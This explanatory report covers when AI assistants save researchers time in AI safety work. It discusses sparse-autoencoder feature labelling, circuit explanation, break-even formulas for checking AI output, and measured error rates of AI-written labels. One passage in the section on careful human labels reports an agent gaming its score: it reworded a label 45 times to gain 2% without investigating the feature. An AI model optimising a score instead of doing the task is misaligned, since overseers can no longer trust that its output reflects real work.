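# When AI assistants save time in AI safety research, and when checking their work costs more than doing it by hand

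## What are AI assistants asked to do in safety research, and what would count as help?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A large part of it, alignment research, is about getting systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Much of the daily work is examining existing models, such as by working out what happens inside them or trying to provoke them into misbehaving. In recent years, researchers have begun to give some of this work to AI systems. Whether that saves time depends on how often the AI gets things right and how long a person takes to check.

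For example, a researcher may want to know what a small language model has learned to represent. A tool has split the model's internal activity into 16,384 unlabelled features. A feature is a direction in that activity that tends to respond to one kind of input, such as the names of months. The researcher has a second AI write a short label for each feature overnight. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, measured about seven seconds and $0.0002 per label with GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model. At that rate, labelling every feature costs a little over three dollars and takes under nine hours with four jobs running in parallel.

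By morning some of the labels are wrong, and they look just like the correct ones. In autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in a research programme called SPAR, checked by hand the first 50 labels that a standard pipeline wrote for a feature set of this size, taken from Google's Gemma 2 model. Nineteen failed their criteria. One label was "short substrings", but the feature responds to tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes) that end in "u". Another named the preposition "on" for a feature that responds to nouns about television. If the same 38% failure rate held for the whole set, about 6,200 labels would be bad, though with a sample of only 50 the number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4,200 to 8,500. If a person needs two minutes to check each label, checking the whole set would take almost 550 hours, or fourteen working weeks.

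### Five kinds of work

The tool that produced the features is a sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, $x$, often a few thousand long. Researchers train a small second network to rewrite that list as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary of directions. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the two halves of the network are

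$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

and training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second counts how many dictionary entries are in use. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ gives its strength on the token at hand. Nothing in this procedure attaches a meaning to a column. People or other models have to supply one afterwards by looking at the text that makes the feature active. In one set of autoencoders for Gemma 3, a later family of Google models, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) shows a feature that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

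McDougall and colleagues released autoencoders with at least 16 thousand features for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, and with up to a million at four layers of each. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, called it "infeasible for humans to manually interpret each one" and built the open pipeline, now known as Delphi, that Parkhamchuk and Payne later tested. Delphi gives a language model some passages in which a feature is active and prompts it to describe the pattern. This description is called a feature label. An AI judge, meaning a language model that scores or grades outputs, then tests the label. For example, given the label "month names" and a batch of sentences, the judge predicts which sentences activate the feature, and its accuracy is the label's score. Scoring labels can cost more than writing them.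 In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), writing labels for 540 features cost about $5 and scoring them cost about $45.

Explaining a circuit is harder, because the parts have to fit together. A circuit is a small set of a model's components that together carry out one behaviour. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tiny two-layer model that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". On the input "x a x b", the right answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. One component in the first layer flags each "x", and another in the second layer averages the flags. Software can already find which components matter for a behaviour, but people still mostly work out by hand what each one does. Khan and colleagues gave that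 job to an AI agent, a language model that plans its own steps and runs code. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by altering the component's activity.

Red-teaming means attacking a model with inputs designed to bring out bad behaviour. Auditing is a wider search for anything wrong with a model. In an automated audit, an AI does this search by talking to the target model or examining its internals. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried a version of the second method. They asked their agent to find features connected with explosives, and it picked out candidates by comparing the model's activity on hazardous prompts with its activity on harmless ones.

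Some safety research is mathematics, for instance a proof that a training method has a certain property under stated assumptions. Here the AI reads a draft and looks for steps that do not follow, but it can pass a bad step or object to a good one. A formal proof checker such as Lean, by contrast, is a program that mechanically checks each step of a proof written in its own language, so it rejects an induction that lacks its base case. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the researcher intended.

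The most ambitious use is to let an AI run a whole experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built what they call automated alignment researchers: agents that propose safety methods, run the experiments and iterate on the results. Their problem was how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. They chose it partly because it is outcome-gradable, which means that a number anyone can compute, without expert judgement, measures success. The number here is the performance gap recovered:

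$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on true answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

### The plan to hand over the work

The proposal to have AI do alignment research in bulk owes a great deal to Jan Leike, who headed the alignment team at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposed training AI on human feedback, training it to help people evaluate AI, and training it to do alignment research itself. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it. Leike and his coauthors believed that evaluating such research is "substantially easier than producing it", but admitted that the models of August 2022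 "aren't sufficiently capable yet". In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would have a team and 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. They had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people, and their first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher".

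Automating safety research was attractive because too few people were available to do it. Perhaps 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022, and training more takes years. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Daniel Filan that recruiting AI "scales so much better and faster than humans do", since it only takes more chips. He added that far more people work on making AI more capable than on alignment, so alignment would gain more if automation helped both groups equally. Wen and colleagues, including Leike, still give the shortage as their motive, saying they have more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Leike expected AI to take over some types of task while people concentrated on those it could not yet do. He said one would want AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to get a lot out of it, which could multiply research output by a hundred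 or a thousand.

### What counts as help

Leike's multiplier is one divided by the share of the work people do themselves, so if they do only 1%, the same people get through a hundred times as much. This leaves out the time they spend checking the AI's work. Suppose people spend a tenth as long checking each piece of the AI's work as they would have spent doing it by hand. Human time per unit of research is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11 of what it was, and the gain falls from a hundredfold to about ninefold.

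Checking time is the human time needed to decide whether an AI output is good enough to use. An AI is net helpful on a task if using it takes less total human time than doing the task by hand to the same standard, counting setup, checking, repair and the harm from errors that nobody catches. For the overnight labels, setup is the afternoon spent getting the pipeline to run, and repair is rewriting the labels that fail. The harm is harder to estimate. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a feature that is activated mainly by informal French, but whose first label mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. A researcher who searches the labels for French will not find that feature and has no way of noticing that it is missing.

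Whether a label is good enough depends on its use. Of the nineteen failures that Parkhamchuk and Payne found, they classified only two as factual errors. Seven labels did not fit the range of inputs that activate the feature. Another seven described inputs when the feature is better explained by its effect on what the model writes next. The remaining three were correct but badly written or far too long. Most of these labels could still serve as a rough index for browsing, but someone who plans to suppress a feature inside a working model needs to know its effect on the output, so the seven labels that missed that effect are useless to them.

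A researcher with a specific question may need only twenty of the 16,384 features, and nobody was going to label them all by hand. The fair comparison is therefore between how long it takes to find and check those twenty with the AI labels and how long it takes to find them without. The thousands of wrong labels that never come up in a search take up none of the researcher's time.

### Three meanings of "capability threshold"

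Discussions of when AI will be good enough for safety research often focus on a "capability threshold", a term that can mean at least three things.

The break-even reliability is how often an AI assistant's output has to be usable before the assistant saves time. It depends on how long the task takes by hand, how long a check takes, and how much damage a missed error does (the next section gives the formula). It does not depend on which model is used, except that some models' output is easier to check than others'.

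"When" in this report's title can also refer to the first generation of model that reaches the required success rate. Khan and colleagues ran the same agent software with four different models on 84 small circuits and tested whether the agent could say what each circuit computes. It succeeded on 25% of the circuits with Qwen-3-Coder-30B (a fairly small open model), 63% with GPT-5.4, 75% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 83% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a project needed 70%, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been good enough. This kind of answer goes out of date with the next model release, though the required rate may stay the same.

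Finally, it can mean how much skill the human checker needs. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on improving sparse autoencoders, three annotators with high-school-level English repeated the AI judge's task of testing labels by predicting from them when a feature would be active. The judge's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time. Almost anyone who reads English can do that check. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, the human checkers were three psychologists. They and an AI judge separately reviewed 723 candidate features for high-level concepts. The psychologists agreed on 138 valid features, while the AI judge kept 286, of which only 103 were among the psychologists' choices. Taking the psychologists as correct, the judge made 183 false accepts (wrong outputs that a checker passes) and 35 false rejects (right outputs that a checker turns down). A team without a psychologist would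 have been unable to tell the 103 from the 183.

These quantities affect one another. A more expert checker may decide faster and miss less, which lowers the reliability the AI needs, so an older model might suffice for one team but not for another on the same task. The threshold therefore depends on the task and the checker, and no single threshold applies to all safety research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, reaches a similar view by dividing the field into running experiments, conceptual work on what to aim for, and the engineering of making particular systems more aligned. He expects experiments to be the most obvious fit for current AI. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it offers no verifiable signal of progress, a point of dispute discussed near the end of this report.

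A single project can include both conceptual and experimental work. Cotton-Barratt counts designing a metric as closer to conceptual work, even when everything that follows is experiment. Wen and colleagues divided their project at about that point. People chose the problem, the data and the score, and AI agents did the rest. The team reports that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have. This is evidence about checking a proposed method once a score exists, but it doesn't show how long people would need to check a score that an AI had designed.

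## When does checking cost more than doing the task by hand?

The more often an AI fails, the quicker it has to be to check its work for delegating to save time. Suppose a researcher needs a script that measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and writing it herself would take 60 minutes. She could instead spend 5 minutes explaining the job to an AI and 15 minutes checking the result. She saves 40 minutes if the script is good, but loses 20 if it is bad, because she still has to write it herself.

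Call the time by hand $H$, the setup time $P$, the checking time $V$ and the chance that the output is usable $p$. If she does the task herself whenever the output fails, her expected time is

$$T = P + V + (1-p)H$$

which is less than $H$ only when

$$p > \frac{P+V}{H}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability, which here is 20/60, or 33%. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time is well above that, and brings the expected time down to 5 + 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes. If the script is long and tangled, so that checking it takes 50 minutes, the break-even reliability rises to 92%. The same AI then brings the expected time to 67 minutes, seven more than she would need without it. Even an AI that never failed would save her only five minutes, because she would still have to explain the task and check the result. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares this limit to Amdahl's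 law in computing, where the part of a job that a tool can't speed up limits the speed-up of the whole.

She could also ask the AI again after a failure. If every attempt has the same chance of success, she needs $1/p$ attempts on average, and the expected time is $(P+V)/p$. That is less than $H$ exactly when $p > (P+V)/H$, so the threshold doesn't move. If she gives up after $n$ failures and does the task by hand, the expected time is

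$$T_n = \left[1-(1-p)^n\right]\frac{P+V}{p} + (1-p)^n H,$$

a weighted average of $(P+V)/p$ and $H$. Retrying therefore magnifies whatever effect the AI already had. With the 15-minute check it cuts 32 minutes to 25, and with the 50-minute check it turns 67 minutes into 69. The assumption of equal chances is doubtful in both directions, since an AI that misread the task once may misread it again, while a researcher who has seen the first failure can write a better prompt.

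Other details can change the break-even reliability a lot. Bad work is sometimes obvious, and if she can reject a bad script in 3 minutes and needs the full 15 only to confirm a good one, the break-even reliability falls from 33% to 17%. Setup time also matters less when many tasks share it. If she spends four hours building a pipeline, and each later task takes only the 15-minute check plus the occasional redo, she has recovered the four hours by the eighth task. She may also be able to repair a bad script in ten minutes instead of starting again, and then even an AI that usually fails can save time.

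### OpenAI's version of the calculation

OpenAI used these formulas in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) to estimate how much time its models could save professionals. The study collected work tasks from 44 occupations and analysed 220 of those tasks in detail. The experts who did the tasks by hand estimated that each took 404 minutes on average, and other professionals reviewed their estimates. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, which is 90 times faster. But an expert grader needed 109 minutes to assess a deliverable, and preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews the model's work once and redoes the task by hand whenever that work isn't better than a human expert's, the speed-up falls from 90 times to 1.12 times.

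| Model | Rated better than the expert's work | Break-even rate | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, retrying until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 27.3% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 27.5% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 27.6% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The break-even rates in the table follow from the reported times. GPT-4o is well below its break-even rate, so using it takes the expert longer than doing the task by hand, and retrying takes even longer. The other three models are above theirs. All four models are old by now, but review time limits newer ones too. As long as review takes 109 minutes, even a perfect and instantaneous model could make this workflow only 3.7 times faster.

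These estimates are probably too pessimistic about GPT-5, because work can be usable without being better than an expert's. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts grade the cases GPT-5 lost, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only 29% of the outputs that didn't win, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times. Lijo makes no assumption about how long repairs take, and concludes only that the speed-up lies between 1.12 and 3.56. The checking time of 109 minutes may also be too high for someone who commissioned the work herself, because the graders had to learn an unfamiliar task and compare at least two deliverables.

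Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. They also left out the time people spend reviewing human work and the chance that the human work is bad too. A later study of the same 220 tasks, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), records time more fully. It includes checking in the time for experts working alone, and setup, prompting, waiting, review and correction in the time for experts using AI.

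Estimates that skip this accounting come out much higher. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude speeds up individual tasks by about 80%, but could not count the time people spend validating its work outside the conversation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic later roughly halved the productivity forecast it had built on such figures, after allowing for how often Claude fails. That correction covers failures, but not the time it takes to notice them. (A later section covers trials that timed people at work.)

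### When the check misses errors

So far the check has been perfect. In practice the researcher will sometimes pass a script with a bug in it, and someone will lose time later, perhaps by running a week of experiments on a wrong number. If $L$ is the time lost to each such false accept, the expected total becomes

$$T = P + V + H\cdot\Pr(\text{reject}) + L\cdot\Pr(\text{false accept}).$$

In the earlier example, the check takes 15 minutes and the AI is right 80% of the time, so 20 out of 100 scripts are wrong. If she misses a fifth of those, she catches 16 and passes four. If each one she misses wastes 900 minutes, about two working days, the expected total per script is 5 + 15 + 0.16 × 60 + 0.04 × 900, or about 66 minutes. The task that seemed to take 32 minutes now takes longer than doing it by hand. The four missed scripts account for more than half of the total. False rejects add much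 less time, about five minutes if she also rejected a tenth of the good scripts.

People make mistakes too, and a fair comparison has to count the time those mistakes waste. If 2% of her own scripts have a bug that wastes 900 minutes, working by hand takes 78 minutes on average. The AI route rises only to about 68, because she writes 16% of those scripts herself. In this example, the AI route is faster on average once her own error rate exceeds 0.7%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes human error in its model of the same choice. In its illustrative case, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, so a quarter of the tasks the worker redoes also fail.

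$L$ is the hardest number to estimate. Lijo instead calculates the "break-even defect cost", which is how large the loss would have to be to cancel the time saved. It equals the minutes saved before counting missed errors, divided by the extra errors per task. In the running example, with no human error, it is 30.4/0.04 = 760 minutes. The researcher may not know how much time a missed bug would take up, but she may well know whether it is more or less than a day and a half of work. Lijo applies the same calculation to an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 finished a task faster but got it wrong more often. There, the tool saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

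If missed errors are that expensive, she should probably check for longer. Lijo takes a formula from the theory of search, in which the chance of having found an error after $V$ minutes is

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If the AI's error rate is $q$ and repairing a caught error takes $R$ minutes, the checking time that minimises the total is

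$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{L-R}.$$

Checking isn't worth the time when the error rate is below $q^\dagger$. In the running example, 15 minutes of checking catches four fifths of the errors, so $\kappa$ is about 9.3 minutes and $q^\dagger$ is about 1.1%. Increasing the checking time to the optimal 27 minutes reduces the expected total from 66 minutes to 53, which makes using the AI faster than working by hand again.

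This relies on a reviewer being able to find every error given enough time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use nearly the same curve but allow for some errors that review never finds. If a tenth of the wrong scripts contain such an error, the lowest achievable total is about 69 minutes, so no amount of checking brings it below 60. This case seems especially relevant to safety research, where a reviewer can read every line of an experiment and still not notice that it measures the wrong thing.

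Choosing the best checking time also requires knowing the AI's error rate. In one of Lijo's examples, with $\kappa$ at 5 minutes, a person who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of visible work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall. A person who underestimates its reliability by the same factor loses only seven minutes. Lijo tested the effect of overconfidence on an AI reviewer, not on people, using financial briefs of which 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

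Averages can also hide longer waits for everyone else who needs the same reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo treat review as a queue, in which the wait depends on the average square of the task times, so a few very long tasks can lengthen it a lot. Suppose tasks arrive at random, one every 100 minutes on average, and one person handles them all. If each takes exactly 60 minutes by hand, a new task waits an average of 45 minutes before she starts it. With the AI and the 27-minute check, the average task takes 53 minutes, but about one in ninety comes back and takes another 900 minutes. Their formula then gives an average wait of about 129 minutes. They also show that a busy reviewer has reason to check less, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. A research group that sends all its AI output to one senior person should expect both effects.

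### Checking a sample

In bulk work, such as labelling thousands of features, the researcher can check a random sample and estimate the error rate of the whole batch. If a share $\hat{e}$ of $n$ sampled outputs is wrong, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})}{n}}.$$

If 10 of 100 checked outputs are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of three percentage points. A range of about two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 16%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many checks.

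Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this kind of approximation usually understates the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The problem is slight for 10 errors in 100 outputs, where an exact calculation gives a range of about 5% to 18% for the error rate. It is much worse when the sample has no errors. Fifty correct outputs give a standard error of zero, yet a batch with nearly 6% of its outputs wrong would still produce an error-free sample of that size one time in twenty.

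At two minutes per label, checking a sample of 100 labels takes a little over three hours, compared with almost 550 hours for all 16,384 in the first section's example. But the sample only gives an estimate of the error rate, not which of the other labels are wrong, so the researcher still has to decide whether to use the batch as it is, check everything or throw it away. Ignoring repair time, checking everything is worthwhile when the error rate times the average loss per wrong label exceeds the two minutes a check takes. If 10% of the sample is wrong, that means a loss of more than 20 minutes per wrong label. But the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 18%, which puts the break-even loss between 11 and 40 minutes. If the average loss falls in that range, a sample of 100 is too small to show whether checking everything is worthwhile.

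The average loss from a wrong label is often tiny because it includes all the wrong labels that nobody ever uses. It may then be best to check a label only when someone is about to rely on it, which would take 40 minutes for twenty labels. This doesn't help with wrong labels that hide a feature from a search, like the French one in the first section.

A team needs far more evidence than a small audit can give to justify skipping checks altogether. Lijo points out that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below $q^\dagger$, the rate below which checking stops being worthwhile, takes about $3/q^\dagger$ outputs in a row without an error. In his example, $q^\dagger$ is 0.85%, so the team would need 352 error-free outputs in a row, all from the same kind of task.

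Small audits also mislead a team that uses them to choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on every kind of task, and the team checks ten outputs of each kind and keeps the kinds with at least nine right. About 38% of the kinds will qualify by luck alone, with an average audit score of 93%, and the team will wrongly conclude that the AI is better at them. Lijo recommends choosing tasks with half of the checks and estimating reliability from the other half.

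### Searching for rare successes

Sometimes nearly every output fails and the project is still worthwhile, because one success is valuable. An AI might propose hundreds of possible proofs, or hundreds of attacks on a model, in the hope that a few work. Nobody would redo the failures by hand, so the useful figure is the cost per success,

$$\frac{P+V}{p}.$$

At a 5% success rate, a researcher sets up and checks an average of twenty attempts for each success. She has to compare that work with what a success is worth to her, or with the work of finding one some other way.

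*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running a Google DeepMind agent on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent's own verifier cut the responses to 212 candidates. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. They therefore had to check about three candidates for each technically correct one, and about fifteen for each one that answered the intended question. If a check took two hours on average (a made-up figure, since the paper doesn't report hours), each of those 13 results would take about 31 hours of checking.

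The longest part of the work was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, rather than checking the logic. Eight of the 13 problems already had published solutions. The team judged that none of the five apparently new results would make a research paper by itself. They add that claims about AI speeding up science tend to present only the successes and leave out the time people spend checking the failures.

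A low success rate also makes it much more important that the checker rarely passes bad work. A checker who recognised all 13 good solutions and wrongly passed 5% of the other 187 would accept about nine bad ones, so roughly 40% of what she accepted would be wrong. On a task where the AI is right 80% of the time, only about 1% of what the same checker accepted would be wrong.

A formal proof checker removes most of that problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models 68 open Erdős problems stated in Lean, with up to $300 to spend on each. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3%, and the others solved none. If every attempt used its full budget, that is about $10,000 per solved problem, but almost none of that is human time, because software accepts or rejects each proof. Bloom had chosen the problems beforehand and reviewed the Lean statements that an automated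 pipeline had written for 18 of the conjectures. In the formula, this moved the work from $V$, which recurs with every attempt, to $P$, which is done once for all the models that ever try the problem.

### The economics of verification

Economists have begun to model what happens when producing work becomes cheap and checking it does not. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give each task two costs, one to automate it and one to verify the result. The cost to automate falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

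$$c_H = w(S)\cdot\frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

where $S$ is the verifier's experience, $w(S)$ is what someone with that experience is paid, and $t_{fb}$ is the time before a mistake would show up by itself. An expert checks faster but charges more, so hiring better checkers doesn't always make checking cheaper.

The verification cost in this model is broader than $V$ above. It includes the time during which someone is responsible for an undiscovered error, even if they spend none of that time looking for it. Safety research covers almost the whole range of how long this can last. A researcher can test a feature label against new text within minutes, whereas a method for supervising systems much more capable than today's might not visibly fail for years.

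Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of verifying a task with the most anyone would pay for it. Among tasks that are cheap to automate, they place those that are affordable to verify in the "Safe Industrial Zone" and those that are too expensive to verify in the "Runaway Risk Zone". By the break-even rule, people should do tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone by hand or not at all. Their model predicts that people will often use the AI without checking its work, because someone else bears most of the harm.

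In the running example, if the researcher doesn't check at all, she spends five minutes, and the expected loss from bad scripts is another 180, for a total of 185. If she bore the whole loss, she would check for 27 minutes. But suppose the bugs mostly hurt other people who build on her results. By Lijo's rule, once her own share of the loss falls below about 12%, she loses the least time by not checking. At that share, she expects to lose about 26 minutes in all, compared with 60 by hand, and the expected loss to other people is more than two and a half hours.

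In a model by Huang and colleagues, a worker's benefit rises or falls in proportion to how much she delegates, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small difference in how well she can detect errors may therefore move her from doing all the work herself to delegating all of it and checking the results. Workers who are poor at detecting errors may delegate too much and check too little. This can be rational for them even though their employer ends up with worse work.

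Catalini and colleagues also expect the gap between what AI can do and what people have the resources to verify to keep widening. Their paper is a theoretical model that doesn't measure the gap, and part of its conclusion follows from their definitions. Once a check is automated, as with a software unit test, they count it as production, so only checks that still need people count as verification. How fast the gap grows in safety research depends on how many of the field's checks can be automated, as Lean has automated checking the steps of a proof.

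*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists five properties that determine how soon AI automates a research task, starting with whether someone can verify the output with little effort. David Africa, an alignment researcher, expects AI to take over well-specified experiments first and judgements about which questions matter last. He thinks new ways to check claims about alignment would help more than anything else to automate the harder conceptual work.

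## How often are AI-written feature labels wrong?

Three groups that checked AI-written feature labels by hand found between about a tenth and a half of them wrong, depending on the features and on how strict the checkers were. Many other features had no pattern that any short label could describe. The automatic score that comes with each label is only a rough guide to which labels are good, which limits how far a researcher can rely on it instead of checking by hand.

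### From activating text to a score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for single neurons in 2023. Trenton Bricken and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoder features later that year, and Paulo and colleagues scaled it to millions of features in 2024. Software runs the model being studied over a large body of text and records the passages where each feature is active. A second language model then writes the label from some of those passages. Paulo and colleagues gave the second model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked.

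If the second model reads only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, it tends to write a short, specific label that misses much of what else activates it. If it reads passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the label can become too vague to be useful.

The AI judge then scores the label in two ways. In a detection test, the judge reads new passages and picks out those that should activate the feature, according to the label. If the label is "month names", it should choose "the trial began in March" and reject "the trial began late". In a fuzzing test, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the label. It should accept a mark on "March" and reject a mark on "trial". With equal numbers of cases that fit the label and cases that don't, guessing would score about 50%.

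These scores partly agree with people's opinions. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, where 1 would mean that both put the labels in the same order.

### What people found when they checked

Parkhamchuk and Payne failed 19 of the 50 labels in the first section's example, but only two of those for factual errors. To pass their demanding standard, a label had to cover most of the feature's activity, fit in two short sentences, hold up against edge cases, draw clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on what the model writes next. One label that failed was accurate but used 89 words to list days of the week and times of day, for a feature that a person described in 14.

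The sample of 50 is small, so the 95% interval around the 38% failure rate is wide, from about 26% to 52%. If only the two factual errors count, the rate is 4%, with an interval from 1% to 13%.

These intervals assume a random sample, but Parkhamchuk and Payne took the first 50 features in the dictionary (the full set of features that an autoencoder has learned). That would matter a lot in some dictionaries. For example, the training of Gemma Scope 2 gives priority to low-numbered features, and *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that good labels were more common among them. The older Gemma dictionary in the SPAR study has no such ordering, so its first 50 features are probably close to a random sample.

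Meng and colleagues also checked 200 features drawn at random from a dictionary of about 262,000 for the largest Gemma 3 model. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. For 155 of the 200, even the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. The labels were accurate for 23 of the other 45 features and inaccurate for 22. Overall, about one in nine of the sampled labels correctly described a real pattern.

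In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers sorted all 16,384 features of a Gemma 2 dictionary into categories. Each researcher reached a final verdict on 85 to 106 features by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. By their totals, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained and 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern. Among the features with a pattern, the labels missed it in 9% to 16% of cases. That is far below the 49% that Meng and colleagues found, perhaps because the *DECODE* researchers saw three labels per feature, each written by a different model, and a pattern was less likely to count as missed if any one label captured it.

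The percentages from Kim and colleagues are rough, because the classifier's judgements often differed from a more careful set that one team member prepared with an AI's help. The classifier scored 0.23 to 0.29 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights every category equally and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The researchers' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, so a quick check by an expert is also far from perfect. However, the reference set contained many difficult cases, because the software had sent the researchers the features it was least sure about.

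### Why careful human labels scored worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to fix Delphi's failures by building an agent with the tools a human researcher would use. The agent could look up passages that activated a feature weakly as well as strongly, and could steer the model by turning a feature up or down while the model wrote. It could also write its own sentences and check whether they activated the feature. To test whether one feature responded to the word "video", for example, it wrote sentences about music videos. The feature stayed inactive, and turned out to be about recorded evidence.

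The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Its labels were often shorter and easier to read than Delphi's, but they didn't score higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne then had experienced interpretability researchers label features with similar tools. On the 27 features that all three methods labelled, the human labels scored much worse than the others.

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
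|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had written their labels to meet the five criteria, so the labels covered edge cases and weak activations. More than 98% of a feature's activations are outside the strongest group, and these are much noisier than the top examples. A label that covers them needs qualifications, which make it harder for the judge to apply. Delphi's label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label added "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. An expert correctly described another feature as predicting a next word related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%.

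Almost all of the gap comes from detection and fuzzing, the two tests that need a judge to apply the label. The embedding test has no judge and measures how similar in meaning the label is to each passage. On that test, the experts came within two points of the others. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models), may therefore have had trouble using complicated labels. The evidence for this is weak, though, because Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between embedding scores and human ratings. They also found that human labels scored about as well as AI ones in their own tests, so the qualifications may have lowered the experts' scores, rather than anything else about how people write labels.

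Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that part of the problem is that many features can't be described accurately in a sentence. The best score any method reached averaged 91.6% for features with at least half their activity on a single token, but only 76.7% for the most diffuse features. Both explanations could be true, because a diffuse feature needs a complicated label and the judge does badly with those.

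The score also made the agent's work worse. In one run, the agent reworded a label 45 times trying to improve the score by 2%, without investigating the feature further. About 15% of the features were better described by their effect on the output, but the agent rarely steered the model because a label about outputs didn't raise the score. A simple script that wrote each label several ways and kept the highest-scoring version beat both Delphi and the agent.

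### Why a high score doesn't certify a label

To test what happens when a team relies on scores alone, Kim and colleagues replaced the human judgements with default cut-offs, and 58% of the features with no coherent pattern passed as well explained. A stricter cut-off would pass fewer of these but also reject more good labels.

Even an accurate label may not distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features from two models that experts had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features, spread over 18 layers. The experts' notes include details that the label leaves out, such as that one feature is active in algebra and another predicts the word "are".

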